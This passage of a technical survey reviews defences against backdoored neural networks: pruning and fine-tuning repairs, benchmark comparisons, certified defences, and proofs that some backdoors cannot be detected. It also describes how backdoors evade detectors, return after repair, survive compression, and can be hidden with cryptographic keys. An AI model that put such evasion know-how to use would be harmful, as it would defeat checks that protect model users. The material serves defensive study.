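In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues conclude that screening during use is attractive in practice but involves a trade-off with speed and false alarms. They also conclude that input-specific triggers and triggers that survive image transformations can get around it. In 2026, Reese and colleagues recommended screening as one layer of protection, alongside continued monitoring and checks on where data and models came from. Screening leaves the backdoor in the network, so it doesn't protect anyone who runs a copy of the model without the screen.

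## Fine-pruning and other repairs of a suspect model

A defender can also try to remove the backdoor from the network itself. A successful repair protects everyone who later runs a copy, and most methods require neither the trigger nor proof that the network has a backdoor. The repair must preserve clean accuracy and use far fewer resources than training a new network.

### How fine-pruning works

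The BadNets experiments found neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a defender could remove such neurons with little effect on ordinary predictions. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the clean set through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure clean accuracy again.
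3. Continue upwards from the least active neuron until accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network, which means training it briefly on clean data.

Suppose the layer has five neurons, and the network has a clean accuracy of 94% and an ASR of 98%. The table uses invented numbers and lists the neurons from least to most active on clean images.

| Neuron | Average activation on clean images | Average activation on triggered images | Clean accuracy after removal | ASR after removal |
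|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 94% | 98% |
| D | 0.05 | 4.20 | 94% | 3% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.70 | 89% | 2% |
| E | 1.60 | 1.50 | Not removed | Not removed |
| A | 2.10 | 1.90 | Not removed | Not removed |

Removing neuron B changes nothing because neither clean nor triggered images activate it. Removing D disables the backdoor because D responds to the trigger. Removing C lowers accuracy on clean images by five points, so the defender stops pruning and fine-tunes the model to recover the lost accuracy. The defender could safely have stopped after D, but has no triggered images with which to measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so keeps pruning until accuracy falls.

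Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. The attack success rate dropped sharply once they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level.

Fine-pruning was tested on three attacks. The first made a face-recognition network that identified 1,283 people mistake anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses for one chosen person. The second made a speech network label each spoken digit as the next one up when a noise pattern was added. The third was the untargeted traffic-sign attack from BadNets, with a Post-it note as the trigger.

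| Task | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning | ASR before | ASR after pruning only | ASR after fine-tuning only | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8%, 97.8% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 99.0%, 98.8% | 77.0% | 13% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 84.9%, 87.3% | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign figures use a different definition of ASR:

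1 − (accuracy on signs with the sticker) / (accuracy on clean signs)

By this measure, the honestly trained network in the BadNets experiments would have scored about 9%. The score after fine-pruning was still 28.8%, so the repair probably left some of the backdoor in place.

### Why it takes both steps

Fine-tuning alone can leave a backdoor neuron unchanged. In the networks that Liu and colleagues tested, a neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted inputs add up to less than zero. Suppose a backdoor neuron's total is about −3 for every clean image. A slight change to one weight might raise the total to −2.99, but the output would still be zero and the loss would stay the same. The gradient for that weight is therefore zero, so fine-tuning on clean images can leave it unchanged.

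The face network is an exception, because fine-tuning alone reduced its attack success rate to zero. A neuron with a low average activation may still respond to a few clean images, which would let fine-tuning change its weights.

Pruning alone works only if clean inputs make little use of the backdoor's neurons. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who expects pruning can make clean and triggered inputs use the same neurons. For a speech network with such a backdoor, pruning could not reduce the attack success rate to 13% without lowering accuracy on clean inputs by 55%.

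Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor that shares neurons with normal behaviour, because clean inputs activate those neurons too. Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate of these backdoors to zero for faces and speech, and from 89.9% to 36.6% for traffic signs.

The repairs took minutes on powerful graphics processors, whereas training a large network from scratch could take days. But Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks and warned that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning would not remove the backdoor.

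### Other ways to choose what to change

Average activation is only a rough guide to which neurons matter to a backdoor. Adversarial neuron pruning (Wu and Wang, 2021) looks for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. It makes the small changes to neurons that most increase the loss on clean images. In a backdoored network, such changes tend to activate the backdoor even without a trigger, an effect that the BAN detector also uses.

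Each neuron gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. If L(m) is the loss on clean images with mask values m, the method chooses m to minimise, in simplified form,

αL(m) + (1 − α)(largest value of L(m + δ) for any small change δ)

The number α balances accuracy under normal conditions against accuracy after the worst small change. The defender then removes the neurons with the lowest mask values.

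Neural attention distillation, by Li and colleagues (2021), keeps all the neurons. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the network on clean data to create a teacher, then trains the original network to imitate it. At several layers, the method computes an attention map, which shows how strongly the layer responds at each position in the image. Training minimises

(loss on clean images) + β(difference between the two networks' attention maps)

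If the suspect network still focuses on a corner where a sticker might appear and the teacher does not, the second term penalises the difference. But the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network, so it may keep part of the backdoor and pass it on.

I-BAU, by Zeng and colleagues (2022), alternates between attack and repair. If w is the network's weights, it solves

minimise over w: the largest average of L(f(x + δ), y) for any small change δ

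In an inner search, the defender looks for one change δ that causes as many errors as possible when added to all the clean images. The defender then trains the network to label the changed images correctly and repeats the search. This resembles Wang and colleagues' retraining on a recovered trigger, but it does not need a separate search for every label.

FT-SAM, by Zhu and colleagues (2023), moves the weights further than ordinary fine-tuning does. A backdoored network may already classify nearly all clean images correctly, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning little to improve. FT-SAM instead minimises the loss after the worst small change to the weights. If the ordinary loss is 0.02 but a small change can raise it to 0.9, FT-SAM tries to reduce the 0.9. Zhu and colleagues had observed that neurons involved in a backdoor often have large weights, which FT-SAM tends to shrink.

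### Opposite masks and critical neurons

Pruning methods usually identify only what to remove. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) also build the opposite of the pruned network, which keeps the suspected backdoor and loses the neurons needed for ordinary recognition. If the division is correct, this opposite network should fail on clean images but still respond to the trigger.

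A network divided cleanly in two might not work at all, so most neurons should belong to both versions. Each neuron therefore has two numbers, a and s. Leaving out a smoothing function that lets the algorithm adjust them gradually, the two masks are

mask = a + s(1 − a)

opposite mask = (1 − a) + sa

If s is 1, both masks equal 1 and both versions keep the neuron. If s is 0, the repaired version keeps the neuron when a is 1, and the opposite version keeps it when a is 0.

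The method first uses clean images to find the neurons that matter for ordinary recognition. It then searches for a change to each clean image that alters the original network's prediction and has the same effect on the opposite network, which lacks those neurons. Such a change therefore probably relies on the backdoor. Finally, the algorithm adjusts the masks so that the change no longer affects the repaired network, while checking that the two versions behave differently.

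The changes found in this way tended to produce the attacker's target label more often than chance. The attack success rate after repair was lower when more of the changes produced that label, which supports the reasoning behind the method.

*CL-Guard* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts by identifying the neurons to keep. It traces each prediction on a clean image backwards through the network and scores every neuron by its contribution. About 30% of the neurons usually rank as important. The method then adds less important neurons until it has kept 60% of the total, trying different combinations to find the one that best preserves accuracy.

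CL-Guard then trains the network with the other neurons switched off, which should weaken the link between the trigger and the target label. This lowers accuracy, so a later stage trains the reduced network alongside the full one. The two share the layers that extract visual features but have separate final classifiers, and each learns partly from the other's predictions. In the researchers' tests, CL-Guard removed backdoors less effectively when they chose the neurons at random or replaced the joint training with ordinary fine-tuning.

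### How the repairs compare

Researchers often test their own repair against a few attacks, using networks and amounts of clean data that differ between studies. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) put many attacks and defences into one software package to make comparisons fairer. Its evaluation covered 12 attacks, 16 defences, four image datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates, and produced 11,492 results.

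Most defences removed the BadNets patch easily. The blended pattern, which dates from the same year as BadNets, remained difficult on all four image datasets. Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets. Success against a patch on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work against other attacks or on other datasets.

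One of the benchmark's scores combines the two effects of a repair:

(fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

An increase in ASR or clean accuracy counts as no change. If ASR falls from 98% to 8% and clean accuracy from 94% to 91%, the score is (0.90 − 0.03 + 1)/2, or about 0.94. A repair that changes nothing scores 0.5, so 0.6 is a poor score.

A higher poisoning rate sometimes made a backdoor easier to remove. For fine-pruning, ordinary fine-tuning and neural attention distillation, the attack success rate after repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain this with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the training set, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed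 it much more.

This example may exaggerate the effect. A clean-label attack on 10% of CIFAR-10 poisons every training image in the target class, which Alberti and colleagues found harms recognition of clean images, so fine-tuning has an obvious fault to correct. The poisoning rate also affected anti-backdoor learning in this test. The 500 images the method isolated were all clean at the 5% rate and all poisoned at 10%.

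Some repairs also depend heavily on their settings. In adversarial neuron pruning, the amount of pruning strongly affected both attack success rate and clean accuracy. With neural attention distillation, too much weight on imitating the teacher damaged clean accuracy, while too little left the blended backdoor in place. I-BAU was less sensitive to its settings. A defender who does not know the trigger has no direct way to choose the setting that gives the lowest attack success rate.

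A repaired network can have a low attack success rate (ASR) and still misclassify many triggered images. Suppose a repair reduces ASR to 5%, but the network classifies only 60% of triggered images correctly. The other 35% receive a wrong label that the attacker didn't choose. Wu and colleagues found that this share tended to be larger for image datasets with more classes.

### How much clean data is enough

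Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench to compare ten repairs with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. The next table shows median results for five of them, across eight attacks, four network designs, three image collections and three poisoning rates. SAU is another method that trains the network on artificially changed images. The accuracy score measures the relative loss of accuracy on clean images, and the recovery score measures how far the network is from classifying triggered images correctly again. Lower scores are better.

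| Images per class | Measure (×100) | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Invertible masks | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ASR | 29.5 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Accuracy score | 3.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 | 19.0 | 23.5 |
| 2 | Recovery score | 66.5 | 65.8 | 38.9 | 55.3 | 57.7 |
| 10 | ASR | 6.0 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Accuracy score | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
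| 10 | Recovery score | 56.1 | 58.5 | 28.5 | 33.7 | 42.1 |
| 100 | ASR | 12.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | Accuracy score | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | Recovery score | 36.7 | 56.9 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 37.1 |

With two images per class, three repairs in the table brought the median attack success rate below 10%, but all three seriously reduced clean accuracy. Invertible masks, the new method, reduced it the least of the three and had the best recovery score. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM was better than invertible masks on all three measures. The main advantage of invertible masks is therefore with very small clean sets.

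Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, had a lower median ASR with 10 or 100 images per class than all five later pruning methods that Dunnett and colleagues included for comparison. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), an earlier benchmark of sixteen repairs by the same team, also found that later pruning methods rarely improved on fine-pruning consistently.

In a preliminary test on vision transformers, which have a different network design, invertible masks reduced the ASR of two attacks to at most 6.9%. Against the Input-Aware Dynamic attack, which gives every image its own trigger, ASR stayed between 67% and 73%, and more clean images did not help.

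The amount of clean data also matters for networks that locate objects in a picture. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reducing the clean data from 5% to 1.25% of the training set raised the median attack success rate (ASR) after repair from 16.3% to 26.9% on a collection of everyday photographs and from 3.7% to 10.8% on a collection of traffic signs.

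### Results by attack

A repair can fail completely on some attacks without the median showing it. Xiao and colleagues published separate results for each of 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training images poisoned. The defender had a clean set a tenth the size of the training data, or about 500 images per class. The table shows ASR after repair for six of the attacks and the average for all 11.

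| Attack | No repair | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Neural attention distillation | I-BAU | FT-SAM | CL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 93.5% | 1.0% | 86.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Blended pattern | 98.2% | 5.6% | 95.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Neuron-targeting attack | 100.0% | 87.9% | 100.0% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% |
| Clean-label patch | 92.9% | 63.8% | 19.0% | 84.4% | 10.6% | 42.7% | 6.3% |
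| Input-Aware Dynamic | 98.9% | 12.6% | 98.2% | 53.6% | 10.0% | 17.8% | 7.7% |
| WaNet distortion | 97.7% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Average of 11 attacks | – | 23.2% | 81.5% | 25.3% | 5.8% | 8.0% | 2.6% |

WaNet defeats many detectors but was one of the easier backdoors to remove. A repair does not need to reconstruct the distortion or recognise it in an image. The clean-label patch was harder for most methods to remove, perhaps because its poisoned images also contain real features of the target class, so the network may be less likely to learn the patch separately from those features.

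Adversarial neuron pruning did surprisingly badly in tests by Xiao and colleagues. It left 86.2% of the BadNets attack in place and reduced clean accuracy from 91.7% to 58.4%. Wu and colleagues had found that it worked relatively well against most attacks in BackdoorBench. The method is sensitive to how much it prunes, which could explain much of the difference even though Xiao and colleagues used that benchmark's default settings.

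CL-Guard had the lowest average ASR, although I-BAU was about three points behind. CL-Guard also preserved more clean accuracy, averaging 92.5% compared with I-BAU's 90.5%. The gap in ASR was much wider on Tiny ImageNet, where CL-Guard averaged 2.1% across nine attacks and the next best method, neural attention distillation, averaged 25.6%. But CL-Guard reduced clean accuracy there from about 57% to 52.5%.

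CL-Guard's developers produced these results themselves, with far more clean data than most of the invertible-mask tests used. The results do not show whether CL-Guard would keep its lead with two or ten images per class.

Repairs have also begun to work on larger image models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) presents OrthoPurify, which uses clean data to build a stand-in for a model trained without a backdoor. In an ImageNet classification test on CLIP, it reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets patch from 95.3% to zero, while clean accuracy went from 70.7% to 70.9%. That test used only this attack, which is usually the easiest to remove.

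### Backdoors that return after repair

A repair that reduces the attack success rate to zero may still leave much of the backdoor in the network. The neurons that detect the trigger could remain, with only their connection to the target label weakened. Rebuilding that connection would then take much less training than planting a new backdoor.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that repaired networks can regain a high attack success rate after only a few epochs of further training. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes measuring how much of the backdoor remains by comparing the trigger's effect on neurons in the repaired network with its effect in the original backdoored one.

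This matters if someone later trains the repaired network for another task using unchecked data. It also affects how researchers should judge a repair, because measuring the attack success rate once, immediately afterwards, cannot distinguish a backdoor that has been removed from one that is inactive.

Ordinary fine-tuning can stop at a point where ASR is low but the network is still close to the backdoored one it started from. Path-Aware Minimization, proposed in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tries to move the network further from that starting point. It guides training using a series of networks whose weights change gradually from those of the backdoored network to those of the repaired one. Its developers report that ASR stayed low after further training in a range of settings.

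In 2018, Liu and colleagues suggested a simpler approach of adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly remove the backdoor, because it would be equivalent to starting again from random weights, but the defender would then lose the benefit of a trained network. Liu and colleagues left open how much noise would be enough.

### Defences on compressed models

Developers often compress a network before using it, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. A common method is quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. For a weight w, the rounded value is

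s × round(w/s)

where s is the gap between neighbouring values. With 8 bits, s is the largest weight divided by 127. If the largest weight is 1.27, the gap is 0.01 and a weight of 0.123 becomes 0.12. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7, so the gap is about 0.18 and the same weight becomes 0.18.

In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested whether five defences could still detect a backdoor after this rounding. They used one type of network and a white 3×3 patch as the trigger, with 10% of the training data poisoned. Only Neural Cleanse detected any of the backdoors.

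| Training images | Precision of weights | Clean accuracy | ASR | Detected by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 90.8% | 99.8% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 52.7% | 91.0% | No |
| German traffic signs | 32-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | Yes |
| German traffic signs | 8-bit | 96.0% | 99.4% | No |
| German traffic signs | 4-bit | 95.6% | 99.3% | Yes |

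Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantisation defeats all five defences, but four of them had already failed on the uncompressed networks, so the experiment cannot show that quantisation made those four worse. They may also have failed because of the set-up. As Pandey and Ye describe it, each defence received the network and a clean dataset, whereas activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data.

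The evidence about fine-pruning is weaker still, because Pandey and Ye used it only as a detector. They flagged a network if more than 0.1% of its neurons were inactive on clean data, but did not prune or fine-tune any network. Their study therefore does not show whether compression interferes with repair.

On the uncompressed CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse recovered a trigger of size 215.6 for the target label, compared with a median of 282.1 across all labels. On the 8-bit network, the size was exactly 27.9 for every label. Pandey and Ye think this is because rounding creates flat areas in the loss, where the search has no gradient to follow.

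That problem may be easier to avoid than the main result suggests. The 4-bit networks had coarser weights than the 8-bit ones, but the researchers ran them with ordinary 32-bit calculations, and Neural Cleanse still worked on the traffic signs. The 8-bit failure may therefore depend more on how the software did the calculations than on information lost through rounding.

Pandey and Ye recommend checking a network before compressing it. This avoids the problem with the search, but other researchers have shown that an attacker can plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the user compresses the network. A defender who checks or repairs the original network would still need to test the compressed version before using it.

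## What can be guaranteed, and what is proved impossible

Researchers tested the detectors and repairs described so far on particular attacks, so good results don't guarantee protection against other attacks. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum number of altered training examples or a maximum trigger size. Researchers have also proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computing, although a defender can sometimes remove them without detecting them.

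### Voting across separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit how much of a system one poisoned example can affect. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the training data into k separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give each incoming input to all k models and output the label with the most votes.

For images, the method adds up the pixel values, divides by k, the number of parts, and uses the remainder to choose the part. With 50 parts, an image whose pixels add up to 123,456 goes into part 6. The choice must depend only on the image. If it depended on the image's position in a list, an attacker could insert one image at the top and move every later image into a different part.

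Adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 32 of 50 models vote "frog", 14 vote "cat" and the other four vote for other classes. The gap is 18 votes. Each model that the attacker switches from "frog" to "cat" reduces the gap by two, so nine switches produce a tie at 23 votes each. The system settles ties by a fixed order of the classes. If "frog" comes first, nine changes to the training data cannot alter the answer. If "cat" comes first, the guarantee covers only eight. In general, the number of changes the system can tolerate is

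(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − b)/2, rounded down

where b is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not.

The proof assumes nothing about the trigger, so it covers distortions, input-specific patterns and clean-label attacks. It guarantees that an input with a trigger gets the label it would have got if the attacker had never touched the data. That label may still be wrong, for example because a sticker hides part of a road sign.

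An altered example counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the original and inserts a new version, which may go into a different part. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers nine added images but only four altered ones. It would cover five added images, about as many as Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack would need in a set of 50,000, but not five altered ones.

The next table shows how many changes the system could tolerate while still classifying half of all test images correctly.

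| Dataset | Parts | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy of the vote | Average clean accuracy of one model | Training time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 0.33 minutes |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 0.27 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.49 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 0.58 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.5% | 23.2% | 0.30 minutes |
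| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.64 minutes |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 1.60 minutes |

The guarantee covers 0.85% of the training set on MNIST but only 0.018% on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 1,000 images with 50 parts, and on about 50 images with 1,000 parts. More parts raise the highest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but make each model less accurate and the votes closer.

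The main drawback is lower clean accuracy. The 50 models reached 70.2% on CIFAR-10, whereas the single networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the same images reached 92% to 93%. Training all 50 models takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and they can be trained in parallel. But the system must run all 50 for every prediction.

The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and had a clean accuracy of 89.0%. The guarantee would cover a semantic backdoor such as the red car, but not an attack that adds a sticker to the training images.

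### Adding noise to the training data

*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that assumes a limit on the size of the trigger as well as on the number of poisoned images. It adapts randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples that adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common prediction. RAB adds noise to the training images, trains a model on them, and repeats this hundreds of times with new noise. The models then vote on each incoming image. Before each model votes, RAB adds that model's own fixed noise to the image, because a model trained on noisy images does badly on clean ones.

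A faint trigger has little effect on this vote because the noise tends to drown it out. If r training images contain the same trigger, the prediction is safe from it when

trigger size < (σ / 2√r) × (z(p_A) − z(p_B))

The trigger size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The method uses the votes to estimate p_A and p_B, the probabilities of the most popular label and the next one, with a margin for sampling error. The function z converts a probability into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean.

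If σ is 0.2, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then z(p_A) is 1.28 and z(p_B) is −1.28, so the guarantee covers triggers up to size 0.256 in one image, or 0.051 in each of 25 images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white has size 1, and a white 4×4 square on a black background has size 4. The guarantee therefore covers only very faint triggers. A distortion such as WaNet's may also be too large, because moving pixels can change many pixel values.

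Weber and colleagues used triggers of size 0.1. They measured accuracy only on triggered images that had fooled an ordinary network, so that network scored 0%. An answer is certified if it is correct and provably safe from the trigger.

| Dataset and trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images RAB classified correctly | Certified correct | Activation clustering, no guarantee |
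|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| MNIST, blended pattern | 92.9% | 92.6% | 39.6% | 23.1% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 60.5% | 56.8% | 42.8% | 24.1% | 27.4% |
| ImageNette, one pixel | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| ImageNette, blended pattern | 94.8% | 91.8% | 29.9% | 9.2% | 46.3% |

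RAB lost at most four points of clean accuracy, but it certified fewer than a quarter of the triggered images. On MNIST and ImageNette (a set of ten ImageNet classes), activation clustering classified more of them correctly, but without proof.

The RAB experiments were also small. The researchers fine-tuned trained networks on only 50 images, or 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, which helps explain why even the ordinary network was right only about 60% of the time. RAB still required 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. Training that many networks on a full dataset would take far more computation than Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains each model on only a small part of the data.

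RAB also leaves a gap for dirty-label attackers, who could still do harm through false labels, because its proof compares the poisoned training set with one that has no triggers but keeps any false labels. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) randomly changes the labels as well, and tests this on the simpler task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart.

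### Certificates since 2025

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses Deep Partition Aggregation as a baseline for systems that learn a new task from a few examples.

Some newer methods work directly on the training process. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) treats data poisoning together with two related problems, unlearning (removing the effect of particular examples from a trained model) and differential privacy (limiting what a model can reveal about any one example). All three concern how far a model can change when a few of its training examples change. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also builds on the connection between poisoning and differential privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) uses $f$-divergences,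 which measure how much two probability distributions differ.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the strongest form of guarantee. It describes its method as the first general framework for "sound and complete" certification of standard training. A sound method never certifies a prediction that an allowed attack could change, and a complete method certifies every prediction that no allowed attack could change. Deep Partition Aggregation is sound but not complete, because it assumes that any poisoned example can fully control the model trained on it.

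Exact certification also leaves the training procedure unchanged, without dividing the data or adding noise. The difficulty is likely to be computation. The time needed for mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even a small neural network has thousands of weights, and training updates them many times.

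### What an undetectable backdoor is

These certificates are of little use to someone who buys a finished model, because they depend on knowing how the model was trained. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a buyer could at least detect a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to alter the last few digits of any requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants.

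Here, a backdoor is "undetectable" if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition therefore allows for a test that works but takes too long to be practical. By contrast, the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues that poisoned data can be identical to natural data applies however much computing power the defender has.

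Goldwasser and colleagues proved one result for testers who can only send queries and another for testers who can read the weights.

The first uses digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check one. In outline, the attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, and a valid signature hidden in the input acts as the trigger. Ordinary inputs almost never contain one, so clean accuracy stays the same. Nobody without the key can find an input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, even after reading the code. However, someone who reads the code may notice the signature check, so the proof of undetectability covers only testers who send queries.

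The second result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The tester may see all the weights and the training data and still be unable to tell the difference.

| | Tester can only send queries | Tester can read the weights |
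|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures are possible | Certain problems in cryptography or statistics are too hard to solve |
| Can someone who has seen a triggered input make new ones? | No | Yes |
| Does the backdoor survive fine-tuning? | Yes, in most natural versions | Not known |

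Most networks in practical use have many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The theorems rule out a test that works on every model, but they do not show that the backdoors attackers usually plant are undetectable. TrojAI's detectors found many of these common backdoors because the poisoned training data had left traces in the weights.

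Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the usual method of training. Fine-tuning such a network would therefore leave its backdoor in place. However, a user might notice that the weights had not changed, and the proof does not cover pruning or adding noise to the weights.

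A buyer could instead ask the company to prove that it trained the model correctly. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but they add a lot of work for the company. In the second construction, the company could follow the agreed training procedure and cheat only in choosing the random numbers, so the buyer would have to supply or check those too.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that treats every model in the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

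The idea comes from a method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds most pairs of numbers correctly but gets some wrong. To add 37 and 45, you can choose a random number such as 20, use the program to calculate 37 + 20 = 57 and 45 − 20 = 25, and then use it to calculate 57 + 25 = 82. The program never adds 37 and 45 directly, so an error on that pair does not affect the result. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake much less likely.

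A similar method works when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. Suppose the correct output is 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model output 100 when x is 5. The defender runs the model at x = 1 and x = 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line through them to x = 5, which gives the correct answer, 11. When the input has many numbers, the defender picks two random points on a line through the input of interest. Each point must look like an ordinary random input, so that the model is probably accurate there. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

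The method needs no access to the weights and no labelled data. The number of queries does not grow with the number of values in each input, but the error does. With 1,000 values per input, the basic version can guarantee an answer within 0.1 only if the model is accurate to within 0.000005 on most inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show how to produce a complete clean model when a few strong patterns in the inputs largely determine the right answer, as in shallow decision trees. A model that is accurate overall must contain those patterns, so the attacker cannot hide them. The defender finds them by querying the model, then remeasures their strengths on trusted data.

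In both cases, the result is essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender can check the model's overall accuracy with a small sample, so the proof needs no unverified assumption about the model. The proofs do assume that the task has a certain form, such as that the right answers are nearly linear, and that inputs are spread evenly over a simple range. Photographs are not spread this way, and nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph is close to any of these functions of its pixels. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could lead to practical defences.

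They also explain why ordinary smoothing, which averages a model's predictions over noisy copies of an input, is not enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proved that this averaging stops small changes to the input from having a large effect, provided the defender knows how large a change the attacker can make. But an attacker who wants to control the answer for one person's tax return can corrupt the model's answers for every similar return, so averaging those answers still gives the wrong result.

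### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who screens inputs during use. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the probabilities with which different inputs occur.
2. A random draw from those inputs selects the trigger, which in this game is one complete input.
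3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer for the trigger but changes the answers to at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must say which.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender could not tell which was which.

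The result depends on the VC dimension of the family of functions the attacker can choose from. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the family can assign every possible combination of two labels. For example, functions that output 1 for numbers above a cut-off and 0 for all others have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single number either label but can never give 1 to a smaller number and 0 to a larger one.

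If d is the VC dimension, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability of about

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

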